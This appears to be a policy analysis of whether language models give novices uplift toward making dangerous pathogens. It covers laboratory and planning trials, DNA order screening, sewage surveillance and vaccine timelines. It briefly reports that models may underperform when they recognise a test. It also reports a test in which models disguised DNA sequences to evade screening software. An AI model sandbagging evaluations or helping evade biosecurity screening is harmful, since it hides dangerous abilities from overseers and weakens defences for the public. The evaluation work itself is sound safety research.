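*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares people without biological training who did biology tasks on a computer, some with language models and some without. Those with models were about four times as accurate. They still did worse than the models working alone, so they sometimes discarded or spoiled the models' good answers.

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants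 worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) succeeded in the three core tasks, the study's main measure, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they learned more from watching someone handle a cell culture than from reading about it.

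Hong and colleagues conclude that the models did not substantially increase novices' success but brought a modest benefit. They had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6 percent did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it does not prove that the models had no effect. The 95 percent interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI. At the upper end, 17 percent of novices would succeed with AI. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model, their best estimate for a typical task was 1.42 times the success rate without AI, with a similar upper limit.

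The trial also tested hosted models from the summer of 2025. CAISI's measurements show that GLM-5.2, which anyone can now download, is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a hosted model released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably more capable than most of the models in the trial. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of a downloadable model this capable.

Reflection AI ran a small trial of open models that involved no laboratory work. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert scored the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for about 85 percent of that group's points.

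Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The study's design can't support that conclusion, because no group worked without AI. One high score also shouldn't be dismissed as an outlier, because with weapons the most successful user matters more than the average. One success among ten novices is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent.

### What no test can rule out

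A trial with no successes has the same weakness as a record with no attacks, and the same bound applies. If none of 100 novices succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which would mean 30 successes among 1,000 people who tried.

Public laboratory trials have also tested only novices. People with some training may gain more from a model because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. They also need less help to become dangerous, so a trial that excludes them could miss the first group to become dangerous with a model's help.

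*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a model may distort the results by performing below its ability when it recognises a trial of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. If the model is hosted, the developer can correct the mistake after release.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. When a developer is deciding whether to publish weights, some risk therefore remains even after a clean result. More testing of the same kind will not remove that risk, so protection against it has to come from something other than the model.

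### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a virus without a sample of it needs its genetic material, and companies sell DNA made to order. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is the only main biological defence that can work before anyone has made the pathogen.

The weakness of screening is that some suppliers don't do it. Suppose companies with 80 percent of the market screen their orders and catch 95 percent of the dangerous ones. If offenders chose suppliers at random, screening would stop 76 percent of their orders. But it won't stop an offender who deliberately picks a company that doesn't screen. Voluntary screening therefore protects much less than its market share suggests, and a rule requiring the remaining companies to screen would help more than one that improves the software at companies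 that already do. Screening also can't stop someone from taking a pathogen from a laboratory or from nature.

Governments have been slow to require screening. American rules issued in 2024 would have made federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without new ones. British guidance from October 2024 was voluntary.

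Models could also weaken the defence itself. In one of the tests Reflection AI used, a model has to disguise ten sequences so that screening software on the test computer will not flag them. Three other models judged the attempts. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46 percent, and Beam got 28 percent. No one ordered any DNA, so the scores do not show whether a real company would have filled such orders. Given these scores, screening companies should still test their software against each new open model.

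### Finding and fighting the outbreak

If prevention fails, whether health authorities can contain the outbreak depends, as in any outbreak, on how contagious the pathogen is and how much of its spread is hidden. Testing sewage can reveal some of this hidden spread, because infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material whether or not they feel ill. Laboratories can test samples for listed pathogens or sequence all the genetic material in them, which can also reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. The United States has had a national wastewater monitoring programme since 2020 and also samples waste from some international flights. Most routine testing, there and elsewhere, is for listed pathogens.

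Even good sewage monitoring detects a new virus late. Suppose a programme can recognise the virus once 0.5 percent of a city of a million people have caught it, and infections double every three days. From a single case, it takes about 37 days to reach those 5,000 infections. If the laboratory needs another week to sequence the samples and confirm the result, about 25,000 people will have been infected by then. Doubling the method's sensitivity would save three days, while cutting the laboratory's week to a day would save six.

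Sewage monitoring is most valuable for a pathogen that spreads for a long time before symptoms appear, as HIV does. If a disease quickly makes people severely ill, doctors may notice it just as early. Sewage monitoring is of little use against a toxin or a pathogen that does not pass between people, because the victims fall ill from the original release.

Vaccines come later still. Researchers published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, and the G7 governments have set a goal of cutting this to 100 days. Even then, a vaccine would come 85 days after a health service that meets the 7-1-7 target had finished its early actions.

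How much it would help to authorise a vaccine within 100 days depends on how fast cases double. If they doubled every two to three weeks, as estimated for Andes virus, they would multiply between about 30 and 140 times in that period. If they doubled every three days, they could double 33 times, more than enough to reach everyone on Earth. Isolation, masks, distancing and other measures would have to slow the spread until people were vaccinated, and manufacturers would still have to produce billions of doses after authorisation. A rapid vaccine programme can therefore save many lives during a pandemic, but it cannot stop the first case from leading to a pandemic.

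### Withhold the model or guard the laboratory?

Some people conclude that developers must stop dangerous biological abilities before release. Anthropic argues from its five cases that no filter can tell a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher by their questions. It sees programmes for vetted users as the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Publishing the weights would make vetting impossible. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Anthropic did this as a precaution with Claude Opus 4. A developer of open weights with the same doubt can take no equivalent precaution unless it can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. The leading candidate for doing so is filtering the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering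 in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering was effective and selective in specialised protein models, but that its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

Others answer that a lack of advice was never the main obstacle. NTIA took this view in 2024, and Reflection AI cites barriers outside the model as one reason for its rating. The low success rates in Hong and colleagues' trial support this view. Most participants failed even though the trial gave them the materials and a fully equipped laboratory. If attempts fail at the physical work, governments should strengthen the defences there. Those defences work whichever model an attacker consults, if any, and the ones that detect and fight outbreaks also help with natural epidemics.

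A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an attack requires five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. If an AI model gives modest help at each step, raising the chance of success by a factor of 1.42 to 71 percent, the chance of completing all five rises nearly sixfold, to 18 percent.

If one of the five steps is physical and has a 1 percent chance of success that a model can't improve, the model's help with the other four raises the overall chance of success from one in 1,600 to about one in 390. Those who emphasise physical barriers can argue that the attack remains very unlikely, while those who would withhold the model can argue that it has become four times as likely and that more people may now try. If the number of attempts also rose from 10 to 100, the expected number of successes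 would rise about fortyfold, from 0.006 to 0.25.

The steps in a real project are not independent, and the trial gives no sign that gains on single steps multiply together. Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimated an improvement of 1.32 times for all three core tasks together, less than for a typical single task. So the present evidence on novices favours those who stress physical barriers. They offer much less evidence about trained people, and their argument depends on defences that governments have only partly built. DNA screening that stopped half of otherwise successful attempts would halve the chance of success at any level of AI ability, but not if offenders could simply go to another supplier.

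The sides could narrow their disagreement with a laboratory trial that includes people with some training and compares a current open model, with its refusals removed, to the internet alone. Such a trial would be hard to finish in time. Hong and colleagues took about eight months from their first session to publication, finishing the last session in August 2025 and publishing in February 2026. Recent estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones in general ability range from about three months to six. The longer estimate follows from CAISI's comparison, since GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, six months after GPT-5.2. On either estimate, a trial of that length that starts when a closed model is released would report after people could already download an open model that matches it. To inform the decision in time, governments would have to keep a laboratory and a pool of volunteers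 ready, test closed models as soon as developers have them, and get the results before anyone publishes comparable weights.
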